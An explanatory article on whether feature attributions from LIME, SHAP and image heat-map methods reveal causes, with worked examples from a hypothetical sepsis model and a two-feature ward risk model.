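# LIME, SHAP and Heat Maps: Do Feature Attributions Show True Causes?

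## What is a feature attribution, and what would make it causal?

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by giving each input a number for its part in that prediction. The best-known methods for tables of data are LIME and SHAP. For images, the numbers usually appear as a heat map laid over the picture. The dispute over how to interpret these numbers is sharpest in medicine, where a doctor may have to act on a prediction and remains legally responsible if the decision is wrong.

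### A sepsis alert and its bar chart

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate the chance that each patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is a function, f, that takes a list x of facts about one patient and returns a probability, f(x). Each fact, such as age, heart rate, blood pressure or the result of a urine test, is a feature. The developers fitted f to the records of past patients, adjusting it until its estimates matched the diagnoses doctors later made as closely as possible. The resulting model combines thousands of small decision rules, and nobody can work out how it gets from input to output by inspecting them, so it is a black box.

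The model returns 30% for one patient, compared with an average of 8% across all the hospital's patients. A bar chart beside the alert lists the features that "drove" the prediction, which are low blood pressure (+12 percentage points), urinary infection (+6), fast heart rate (+3) and age (+1). Two more features, a second blood pressure reading (the average over a heartbeat) and the presence of a urinary catheter, have bars of zero length.

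Each bar is an attribution. The chart is a post hoc explanation because a separate procedure computed it after training, and a local one because it concerns a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model over many cases, for instance by averaging the lengths of the bars over a year of admissions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from interpretability, which they define as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. By that definition, the hospital's model is not interpretable, even with a bar chart attached, whereas a one-page checklist that adds up points for symptoms is.

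The 8% is the baseline against which the method compares the prediction. The bars add up to the 22-point difference between the two figures, a property called completeness. If φᵢ is the score of feature i, d is the number of features and x′ is a reference patient, completeness means that φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′). Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, observe that it makes no sense to ask how far an input is responsible for an output until someone specifies what the input should have been instead. Common choices of reference are a record of all zeros, the average patient, or a sample of patients from the training data. The choice affects the scores. If the reference were the patients of an intensive-care unit, where low pressure is common, the top bar would probably shrink, even though the patient and the model were the same.

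### Three questions behind one chart

The word "drove" leaves open which question the chart answers. An engineer checking the software wants to know which entries made the model return 30%. An epidemiologist might want to know which features are associated with sepsis in the hospital's records. The doctor at the bedside wants to know which features would change what happens to this patient if somebody changed them.

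The answers can differ feature by feature. Here they are for four features of the imaginary hospital, given some assumptions explained below.

| Feature | Would editing the entry change the model's output? | Does it go with sepsis in the records? | Would changing it in the patient change the chance of sepsis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second pressure reading | No | Yes | No |
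| Urinary infection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Urinary catheter | No | Yes | Yes |

Entering a normal blood pressure lowers the model's output. But the sepsis caused the low pressure, so a drug that raises the pressure doesn't treat the infection. If the hospital had trained the model to predict death instead, the last column would say "yes", since low pressure deprives the organs of blood. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, uses a nearly identical case. A clinician who sees low blood pressure at the top of the list will naturally explain it as an effect of sepsis. That account is plausible, but it assumes that the model picked up something clinically relevant and that the attribution reflects it faithfully.

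The second pressure reading rises and falls with the first, so it is about as strongly correlated with sepsis. This model uses only one of the two. A model trained on the same records with a different random seed might use the other, and its attribution chart would then look different for the same patient.

Suppose the catheter affects sepsis only by letting bacteria reach the bladder and cause a urinary infection. Once the model has the urine test result, the catheter adds nothing to the prediction, so the model does not use it. Yet not inserting the catheter at admission would have lowered the patient's risk. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in general, noting that an upstream cause can have a large effect on the outcome and almost no predictive score because a later variable already carries its information. A ward manager who used the chart to decide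 what to fix would miss the catheter.

### Observing and intervening

We need notation from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, to state the doctor's question exactly. P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happen to have X = x. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability of y if we set X to x for the whole population. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-notation in the 1990s. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) identifies the second probability with what is normally measured by a controlled experiment that assigns values of X at random.

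Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, show the gap between association and causation with an invented population of twenty Greek gods, some of whom receive a heart transplant. Of the 13 who get one, 7 die (54%), compared with 3 of the 7 who don't (43%), so transplants look dangerous. Because the population is invented, the book can also list each god's outcome with and without a transplant. Ten of the 20 would die if everyone had the operation, and ten would die if no one did, so on average the transplant has no effect. The observed difference could arise if the sicker gods were the ones who got transplants.

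The two quantities can even point in opposite directions. In another of the book's examples, aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years, but doctors give it mostly to people at high risk of heart disease, so those who take it die 1.5 times as often as those who don't. A physician who withheld aspirin because of the second figure would harm patients. Yet a model trained on those records could correctly predict a higher risk of death for a patient who takes aspirin, and an attribution method could correctly draw a bar showing that aspirin raised the prediction.

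The doctor's question has no clear answer for some features. Nobody can set a patient's age. Weight can be changed, but Hernán and Robins point out that losing weight by eating less, by exercising or through genetic manipulation would affect mortality differently, so "the effect of weight loss" means little until someone specifies how the weight is lost.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects, with no loops. For the sepsis case, it could be catheter → urinary infection → sepsis → low blood pressure. As *Causal evidence in health decision making* stresses, leaving out an arrow means assuming that there is no such effect. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe an intervention as cutting a variable off from its usual causes, which means deleting every arrow that points into it and fixing its value. If we set the blood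 pressure by hand, we delete the arrow from sepsis, and the sepsis doesn't change because no path leads to it from blood pressure. If we set the catheter to "none", the arrows leading out of it remain, so the change travels down the chain.

Three positions in a graph come up often. One is the confounder, a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, illustrates it with a 1986 comparison of kidney-stone treatments. Open surgery cleared more stones than a less invasive procedure did, among both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Over all patients, though, the less invasive procedure seemed more successful (82.6% against 78.0%). Doctors had tended to choose the less invasive procedure for small stones, which are easier to clear, so stone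 size influenced both the treatment and its success.

A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. Exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol, and Glymour warns that a study which holds cholesterol fixed will make exercise look less useful than it is. Urinary infection is the mediator between the catheter and sepsis, which is why the catheter's bar has zero length.

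A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed or selecting people by it can distort the association between them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most people tested were severely ill or health workers, so severity and occupation were both causes of testing. Among those tested, health workers had less severe disease, so the job looked protective in studies that used the test data.

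### Why a predictive model does not separate causes from correlates

Training rewards a model only for estimates close to the recorded outcomes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have low blood pressure, and 40 of those 100 have sepsis, as do 40 of the other 900. From blood pressure alone, the best estimates of sepsis risk are 40% for patients with low pressure and about 4% for the rest. These estimates are the best whether sepsis lowers blood pressure, low blood pressure causes sepsis, or a third condition causes both.

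The patient records do not determine what would happen after an intervention. If sepsis lowers blood pressure, restoring normal pressure in all 100 patients leaves 80 cases of sepsis. If low pressure were the cause, and nothing confounded the two, it would leave about 44. The same records and the same best predictor fit both explanations, so further training on those records would not help the model distinguish between them. Pearl makes the general point that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not determine whether curing the symptom would cure the disease, and that every causal conclusion drawn from observational data rests on some causal assumption that those data cannot test.

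With three or more variables, though, the pattern of which ones are independent of which can sometimes rule out particular graphs. Hernán and Robins work through a case in which it does, but they need to know the time order of the variables and to assume that no effects cancel exactly. When just two variables are strongly associated, knowing the time order rules out only one explanation. If B comes before C, then C did not cause B, but an unmeasured common cause remains possible. An ordinary predictive model estimates the outcome from the features without testing for such patterns or searching for a graph.

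A feature can also be useful to a predictor without causing the outcome. Martin and Haufe imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified equation, diabetes adds 40 to the reading, and so do 100 grams of carbohydrate. Breakfast doesn't cause or prevent the disease, but a high reading after a large breakfast is weaker evidence of diabetes than the same reading on an empty stomach. A good model therefore lowers its estimate when the breakfast was large. Glucose is a collider, meaning that both diabetes and breakfast affect it, and the model links breakfast to diabetes because it takes glucose into account. Removing breakfast from the model because it isn't a cause would make the predictions worse.

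None of this is a defect for someone who wants forecasts. SHAP's own documentation includes a warning about causal use, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors. They distinguish prediction tasks, where a stable correlation is enough, from causal tasks, where someone wants to know what to change. They add that many training procedures favour simple models, so a single feature that summarises several causes can displace the causes themselves. This becomes a problem when a second team uses a forecasting model's attributions to choose actions.

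### Two causal claims

People who call an attribution causal may mean either of two things, and the rest of the discussion tests both.

As a claim about the model, a high score means that an input caused the output. If that entry had been different and the others had stayed the same, the model would have returned something else. Janzing and colleagues make this precise by distinguishing a patient's true feature from the value entered into the algorithm. They note that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. Anyone with access to the model can check the claim by changing the entry and running the model again.

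The claim about the world is that a feature with a high score is a cause of the outcome itself, so changing that feature in a patient would change the patient's outcome. Flaxman and colleagues write this effect as E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)], the difference in the average outcome between setting the feature one standard deviation above its mean and setting it one below. Checking the claim requires either an experiment on patients or observational data and assumptions about the causal graph.

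The claims coincide under strict conditions. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider the average change in a model's output when a feature switches from absent to present and the other features keep their values. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data precisely, no relevant variable can be missing, the dependences in the data must be exactly those the causal graph implies, and no feature can be an effect of the outcome. The sepsis model fails the last condition because one of its inputs, blood pressure, is an effect of sepsis. Even a model that met all four conditions would give the catheter a zero, because the catheter is an indirect cause.

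CHAI writes that "XAI explains the model, not the world", which implies that attributions show what causes the model's output but not what causes events in the world. In the same post, however, CHAI warns against reading LIME and SHAP scores causally even as accounts of the model. Sarpong and Commey hold that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution. Janzing and colleagues think that Shapley-based scores like SHAP's can measure the causal influence of inputs on the output, if the method averages over the left-out features in the right way. Whether attributions show causes within the model is therefore also disputed, and the answer depends on how each method calculates its scores.

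## How do LIME and SHAP score the features in a table?

LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered copies of a patient's record and combine the outputs into one score per feature. They alter the record and combine the outputs in different ways, so they can score the same feature differently for the same patient.

### A risk model with two features

Suppose a ward predicts a complication from two yes-or-no features. Let a = 1 if the patient has low blood pressure and b = 1 if the patient has a urinary infection. The model's estimate of the risk, in percent, is

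f = 10 + 20a + 10b + 30ab.

The estimate is 10% for patients with neither problem, 30% for those with only low pressure, 20% for those with only an infection, and 70% for those with both. The term 30ab is called an interaction because it adds 30 points only when both problems are present. We assume that a and b behave like two independent coin flips, so each of the four kinds of patient makes up a quarter of the ward and the average estimate is 32.5%. The patient in question has both problems, so a = b = 1 and f = 70.

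Low blood pressure adds 20 points in a patient without an infection and 50 in a patient with one. There is more than one sensible way to reduce these two numbers to a single score for low blood pressure's share of the 70 points.

### LIME fits a simple model around one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. A complicated function may look roughly like a straight line or a flat plane near a single point. LIME therefore fits a linear surrogate model near the patient and presents its coefficients as the explanation. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only requires running f, without access to its internal workings.

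LIME first converts the input into an interpretable representation, a list of on/off switches that a person can understand. For a text, each switch might stand for the presence of a word, even if the classifier works with long lists of numbers derived from the words. For an image, each switch stands for a patch of similar pixels. The input being explained has every switch on. LIME then makes perturbed samples by turning off random sets of switches, converts each sample back into a form the model accepts, and records the model's output.

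The surrogate is the solution to this problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

Here x is the input, f is the black-box model and G is a family of simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear ones, g(m) = w₀ + w₁m₁ + … + w_d m_d, where the mask m lists the d switches as ones and zeros. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. "Argmin" means that ξ(x), the explanation, is whichever g makes the total smallest. The misfit is a weighted sum of squared errors over the samples z and their masks m:

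L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(m))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

The weight π_x(z) is the proximity kernel. D is a distance between the sample z and the input x, and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. A sample identical to x has weight 1, one at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02.

Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero when an explanation has at most K nonzero coefficients and to infinity otherwise, so no explanation lists more than K features. Searching all sets of K features would take too long, so they select K features with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the coefficients of those K features by weighted least squares.

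For the ward's model, the simplest LIME-style fit uses each of the four possible records once, with "off" meaning 0. If all four have equal weight, the best-fitting plane is 2.5 + 35a + 25b, where a is low pressure and b is infection. Low pressure scores 35 because it adds 20 without an infection and 50 with one, and 35 is the average. The plane estimates 62.5 for the patient instead of the model's 70, because it has only three adjustable numbers and cannot pass through four points that include an interaction.

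A kernel changes the scores, even for the same model and patient, because it defines which records count as "near". A record that differs from the patient's in one feature has D² = 1, and the record with both features off has D² = 2. If w = exp(−1/σ²) is the weight of a record with one difference, then the score of a is 50 − 30w/(1 + w) and that of b is 40 − 30w/(1 + w). A width of σ = 1 gives scores of about 42 and 32. As the kernel narrows, w approaches zero and the scores approach 50 and 40, which are the drops in the estimate when we switch off one feature and leave the other on.

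Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear surrogate will be faithful if f is strongly non-linear even close to x. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. The LIME software returns R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The equal-weight plane has an R² of 0.89, which looks reassuring, but it leaves out the interaction, the largest term in the formula.

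LIME's developers also tested whether it finds the features a model uses. On book and DVD reviews, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used no more than ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME can pick out the right features in simple text classifiers, but it doesn't show that the sizes of the scores are right.

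### How the tabular version draws its samples

A blood pressure has no natural "off" value, whereas a word can simply be deleted. By default, the public LIME software splits each numerical column of the training data into quartiles, four bins with equal numbers of patients, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. A column's switch is on if the sample's value falls in the same bin as the patient's. The resulting bar is therefore the score for a range, such as "pressure below 100", not for blood pressure as a whole.

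To create a sample, the software picks one of the four bins at random in each numeric column. It then draws a value from a bell curve with that bin's mean and spread, cut off at the bin's edges. In a column of categories, it draws each category in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data. By default, it makes 5,000 samples and fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

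Since this doesn't use the patient's exact values, two patients who fall into the same bin in every column get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model gives them different risks. A patient whose blood pressure crosses the edge of a bin by one unit may get a quite different explanation. The software also samples each column separately, which removes any correlation between columns. In the sepsis example, it would pair a low first blood pressure reading with a high second one, and the scores would depend partly on the model's output for these implausible records.

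The kernel is also less local than the method's name implies. In the tabular software, the weight is exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of columns in which the sample falls outside the patient's bin. (This is the original paper's kernel with σ² = 2ν².) According to the documentation, the default width ν is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. A typical sample falls outside the patient's bin in three quarters of the numerical columns, yet at the default width it gets about half the weight of a perfect match. A sample that falls outside in every column gets 0.41. The default explanation therefore draws on the whole range of the training data, not just on patients similar to this one.

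When the kernel is very wide, Garreau and von Luxburg show that the score of feature j approaches

p/(p − 1) × (average output in the patient's bin of j − average output over all samples),

where p is the number of bins. The ward's features take two values each, which act as two bins, so the score of low pressure is 2 × (50 − 32.5) = 35, as before. With the software's default width for two columns, the scores would be about 38 and 28.

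In the ward's model, changing the width moves both scores by at most 15 points and never changes their order. The width can matter more in complicated models. In a non-linear model of wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature whose score was negative at some widths and positive at others, so the width could determine whether the feature appeared to count for or against the prediction. At extremely small widths, the ridge penalty outweighs the data and all the scores shrink towards zero. For these reasons, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels, and they consider the default width satisfactory.

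LIME's bins can make its scores misleading even when the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, for an example near the middle of every range. LIME gave clearly non-zero scores with four bins per feature, but all ten scores were close to zero with five. In a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between the average value in the example's bin and the average over the other bins. With five bins, the example falls in the middle bin, where that difference is zero.

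*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) had earlier analysed a simplified version of LIME, which had a related failure. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally, the scores were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the score of x₂ disappeared. The default software doesn't have this fault, because the width doesn't affect its scores for linear models.

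The two analyses also show that, for a linear model, each LIME score is proportional to the feature's coefficient, and features that the model ignores get a score of zero apart from sampling noise. More samples reduce that noise but do not remove the dependence on bins and width, because those settings are part of the score's definition.

### SHAP shares out the prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same additive form:

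g(m) = φ₀ + φ₁m₁ + … + φ_d m_d.

Here φ₀ is a base value, φᵢ is the score of feature i, and mᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing. Lundberg and Lee proposed choosing the scores with the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing what a group of players earns together. They called the result SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used Shapley values to explain individual predictions, as Sarpong and Commey recount. Lundberg and Lee connected Shapley values to LIME and the other methods and found more efficient ways to estimate them.

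In SHAP, the features take the place of the players, and the prediction takes the place of their earnings. To apply the rule, we need the value v(S) of every set S of features. This is the model's average output when the features in S have the patient's values and the others vary. The ward's two features are independent, so we can avoid the dispute over how to vary correlated features. If we know neither feature, the average output is v(∅) = 32.5. If we know only that the pressure is low, the output is 30 or 70 with equal chances, so v({a}) = 50. Likewise, v({b}) = 45, the average of 20 and 70. If we know both features, v({a, b}) = 70.

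Now let the features join one at a time and credit each with the change it brings. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

| Order of joining | Credit to low pressure (a) | Credit to infection (b) |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 50 − 32.5 = 17.5 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| b, then a | 70 − 45 = 25 | 45 − 32.5 = 12.5 |
| Average | 21.25 | 16.25 |

The two scores add up to 37.5, which is 70 − 32.5. For a set F of d features, the general formula is

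φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The first bracket is the fraction of all d! orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the amount i adds when it joins S. With two features, S is either empty or contains only the other feature, and the fraction is one half in both cases.

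### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee justify the choice of the Shapley value by three properties. The first, local accuracy, is another name for completeness. SHAP satisfies it in the example, since 32.5 + 21.25 + 16.25 = 70, whereas LIME's equal-weight plane gives 62.5. The second, missingness, requires a feature that is absent from the input to get a score of zero, so it has no effect in a table where every column has a value.

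Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the feature adds at least as much in a new model as in the old one, whichever other features are present. Suppose the ward's developers raise the coefficient of a from 20 to 25. Low pressure now adds more in every patient, and its SHAP score rises from 21.25 to 23.75. A method without this property could lower a feature's score even though the new model depends on it more.

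According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, the Shapley values are the only scores of the additive form that satisfy all three properties. Other methods in the class must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee also argued that symmetry, a further condition in earlier game theory, was redundant. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every set of other features.

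*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that symmetry is not redundant. In its counterexample, the Shapley value gives each of three variables a third of the total, while another rule that satisfies the three properties gives everything to one variable. Similarly, if we always add a before b in the ward's model instead of averaging over orders, the scores are 17.5 and 20. These add up correctly and satisfy missingness and consistency, yet they rank the infection above low pressure. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) repairs the theorem by adding a form of symmetry and restricting the consistency condition. The error therefore does not undermine SHAP's scores, but the three advertised properties alone do not uniquely determine them.

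Shapley's original theorem has four axioms. Efficiency corresponds to local accuracy, and symmetry is the condition just described. Under the dummy axiom, a player who never adds anything scores zero. Under additivity, if we add two games, each player's score in the combined game is the sum of that player's scores in the two.

Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which we can follow in the example. Feature a alone adds 17.5 to the base value of 32.5, b alone adds 12.5, and the two together add 37.5, which is 7.5 more than the sum of their separate amounts. So we can write the game as a sum of three simpler ones, worth 17.5 if a is present, 12.5 if b is present, and 7.5 only if both are. The dummy and efficiency axioms give the 17.5 to a and the 12.5 to b. Symmetry and efficiency split the 7.5 equally. Additivity lets us add up the shares, so a gets 17.5 + 3.75 = 21.25 and b gets 12.5 + 3.75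 = 16.25. Any game can be broken up like this, so the axioms allow only one set of shares for a given v.

### Computing SHAP values

A model with d features has 2^d sets of features, more than a billion for d = 30. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features. Beyond that, software has to sample or use the structure of the model.

Linear models are the easy case. If f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and the features are independent, then

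φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]),

where E[xᵢ] is the average value of feature i. A feature with a large coefficient gets a score of zero if the patient's value is average. The base value is the average prediction, E[f(X)] = w₀ + Σ wᵢE[xᵢ]. Lundberg and Lee's paper prints the intercept w₀ alone, which breaks local accuracy unless the average terms happen to cancel. Without its interaction, for instance, the ward's model would be 10 + 20a + 10b. The patient's scores would be 10 and 5, and the average prediction would be 25, which gives the correct total of 40. Starting from the intercept would give only 25.

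Kernel SHAP works for any model and uses the same kind of weighted regression as LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns exact Shapley values if it covers all masks, has no complexity penalty, and weights a mask with |m| features switched on by

π(m) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |m|) · |m| · (d − |m|)],

where C(d, |m|) is the number of masks of that size. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the patient. Kernel SHAP's are highest for masks with nearly all features on or nearly all off, and lower in between. With four features, a mask with one or three features on has weight 1/4, and a mask with two has weight 1/8.

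The masks with everything on and everything off have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model exactly there. In the ward's example, this fixes φ₀ at 32.5 and the sum of the two scores at 37.5. The remaining masks have equal weight. Without the constraint on the sum, they would give a score of 17.5 for a and 12.5 for b. These add up to only 30, so the least-squares fit raises each by 3.75, which again gives 21.25 and 16.25.

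When there are many features, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of masks, so its scores are estimates. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it reached a given accuracy with fewer runs of the model than a method that samples the orders in which features are added. The tests also showed that LIME's scores can differ substantially from the SHAP values.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling masks when the model is built from decision trees. Many models for tables of data are sums of hundreds of trees. In each tree, a patient's answers to a series of questions lead to a leaf that holds a number. The ward's model is a single tree with a question about a, then one about b, and leaves of 10, 20, 30 and 70. To find v({a}), we follow the patient's answer about a, then take both branches at the question about b, weighting each by the share of patients who go that way. Half the weight falls on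 30 and half on 70, so v({a}) is 50.

Repeating this for every set of features would still take exponential time. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced an algorithm that handles all the sets in one pass by tracking what proportion of them reaches each leaf. Its running time does not double with each extra feature. Instead, it grows in proportion to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that is 400,000 units of work. Additivity lets the algorithm treat each tree separately and add the scores. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the time further by using polynomial arithmetic.

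### Three pairs of scores for one patient

The same patient now has three pairs of scores, and none of them contains an arithmetical mistake.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 21.25 | 16.25 | 37.5 | How do we divide the gap between this patient's estimate and the average patient's? |
| LIME-style fit, equal weights | 35 | 25 | 60 | How much does switching a feature on add, averaged over the other being off and on? |
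| LIME-style fit, very narrow kernel | 50 | 40 | 90 | How far does this patient's estimate fall if we switch off one feature only? |

The scores of 21.25 and 35 differ because the two methods treat a missing feature differently. SHAP treats a missing blood pressure as unknown, and half the patients on the ward have low pressure. The LIME-style fit treats a missing pressure as normal. If we keep Shapley's rule but compare the patient with someone who has neither problem, the values of the sets become 10, 30, 20 and 70, and the Shapley scores become 35 and 25. These scores match the equal-weight fit because there are only two features, and they add up to the 60-point difference between 70 and 10.

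The scores of 50 and 40 add up to 90, more than the patient's whole estimate. Switching off either feature removes the 30-point interaction, so both scores include it. Each score is correct for switching off that feature alone, but their sum overstates the effect of switching off both by 30 points. SHAP's scores can be added up, but neither one is how much the output would drop after a particular edit. For example, the SHAP score for blood pressure is 21.25, but entering a normal blood pressure would lower the estimate by 50.

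Sarpong and Commey make the same point about references using an even simpler case, f = x₁x₂, where both features equal 1. If the reference is a record of two zeros, each feature gets a score of one half. If the reference instead has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a common gradient-based method gives all the credit to x₂, the only feature that differs.

### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

The axioms and a definition of v together determine SHAP's scores. The proof that these scores are unique doesn't establish whether an explanation should satisfy the axioms.

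Lundberg and Lee offered some evidence that the axioms match people's intuitions. They told online participants about a sickness score that is 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both, and 0 for neither, and asked them to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms. Others divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and were paid, as a group, according to the highest of those numbers. SHAP divides the sickness score into 1 and 1, and the profit into $3, $2 and nothing. The participants' most common answers agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME or another method, DeepLIFT. However, the experiment had only 30 people in one part and 52 in the other, and it asked them to share out a total, which is the problem Shapley's rule was designed for. A doctor may instead want to know what the model would return for a different blood pressure.

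Additivity is the most contested axiom. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that dropping any one of the axioms makes other rules possible, and that the meaning of the sum of two games is not very clear. It quotes the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Additivity also suits some models better than others, even though SHAP can be applied to all of them. The paper gives the example of a model that multiplies together independent features with averages of zero. Leaving out any feature brings the average output to zero, so SHAP gives every feature an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. Yet the paper concedes that additivity seems necessary if the scores are to mean anything for models that really are sums.

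*Feature Importance* (2023) asks why a feature's score in a statistical model should depend on every possible subset of the other features. Smaller groups of players could have formed in a game, but a hospital may never run its model with only three of its thirty features. The paper also questions what the size of a score means. If one feature scores ten times as high as another, it is unclear in what sense it is ten times as important.

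Very different models can also share the same scores. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) traces this to linearity, a stronger form of additivity. The paper proves that with three or more players, we can alter a game so that every Shapley value stays the same but the best order for adding the players, the one that raises the total soonest, changes. Different models can share scores even with only two features. A second ward's model might return 50% for patients with neither problem, 10% for low pressure alone, 0% for an infection alone and 70% for both. The average is again 32.5%, and SHAP again gives the patient with both problems 21.25 and 16.25. We can't tell the two models apart from this patient's scores, even though an infection alone raises the estimate by 10 points on the first ward and lowers it by 50 on the second.

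## How do heat maps pick out the pixels behind an image classification?

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, far too many for SHAP's sums over sets of features. LIME reduces the number of features by grouping pixels into patches. Most other heat-map methods rely on the classifier being a neural network, as image classifiers usually are. A neural network computes a score for each class by passing the image through many layers of simple operations. Software can work backwards through the layers and find, in one pass, how steeply a class score rises or falls with each pixel.

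An image with two pixels is enough to compare the methods. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a model looks for skin lesions using one pixel p inside a spot and one pixel q on the skin around it:

S = q(1 − p).

The score S is high when the spot is dark and the skin is light. Our image has a black spot (p = 0) on white skin (q = 1), so S = 1. Both pixels are decisive, since turning the spot white or the skin black would lower S to 0.

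### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest heat map is the gradient, E(x) = ∂S/∂x, which measures how fast the class score S changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers. In the lesion example, the gradient is −1 for the spot pixel and +1 for the skin pixel. The user must decide how to merge the three colour channels and whether to show the sign. Many displays show only absolute values, which would make these two pixels look the same.

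The gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a standard network operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although it is the only reason the output is 1.

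Gradients in deep networks also jump about from pixel to pixel, which makes the maps look like static. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in *SmoothGrad* (2017), averages the maps of N noisy copies of the image:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) Σ E(x + gᵢ), with each gᵢ drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²).

The result is the average slope in a neighbourhood of the image, and σ sets the neighbourhood's size. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), SmoothGrad's inventors recommended a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values because the maps looked sharper. Sharpness doesn't show whether a map matches the network's computation.

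*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes SmoothGrad as a response to both noise and saturation. But SmoothGrad does little about saturation when the input is far out on a flat stretch. If x in the example above can range from 0 to 2 and σ is 20% of that range, only about 0.6% of the noisy copies land on the slope, and the average gradient is 0.006. Galinkin also reports a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that a version of LIME for continuous inputs gives the same explanation on average as SmoothGrad if both use the same normally distributed noise.

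### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x′, usually all black, and fades in the real image x along a straight line. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The integral is the pixel's average slope along the way. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

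The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness, so each one measures a pixel's share of that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the shares can be read as approximate shares of the whole score S(x). A black image usually meets this condition.

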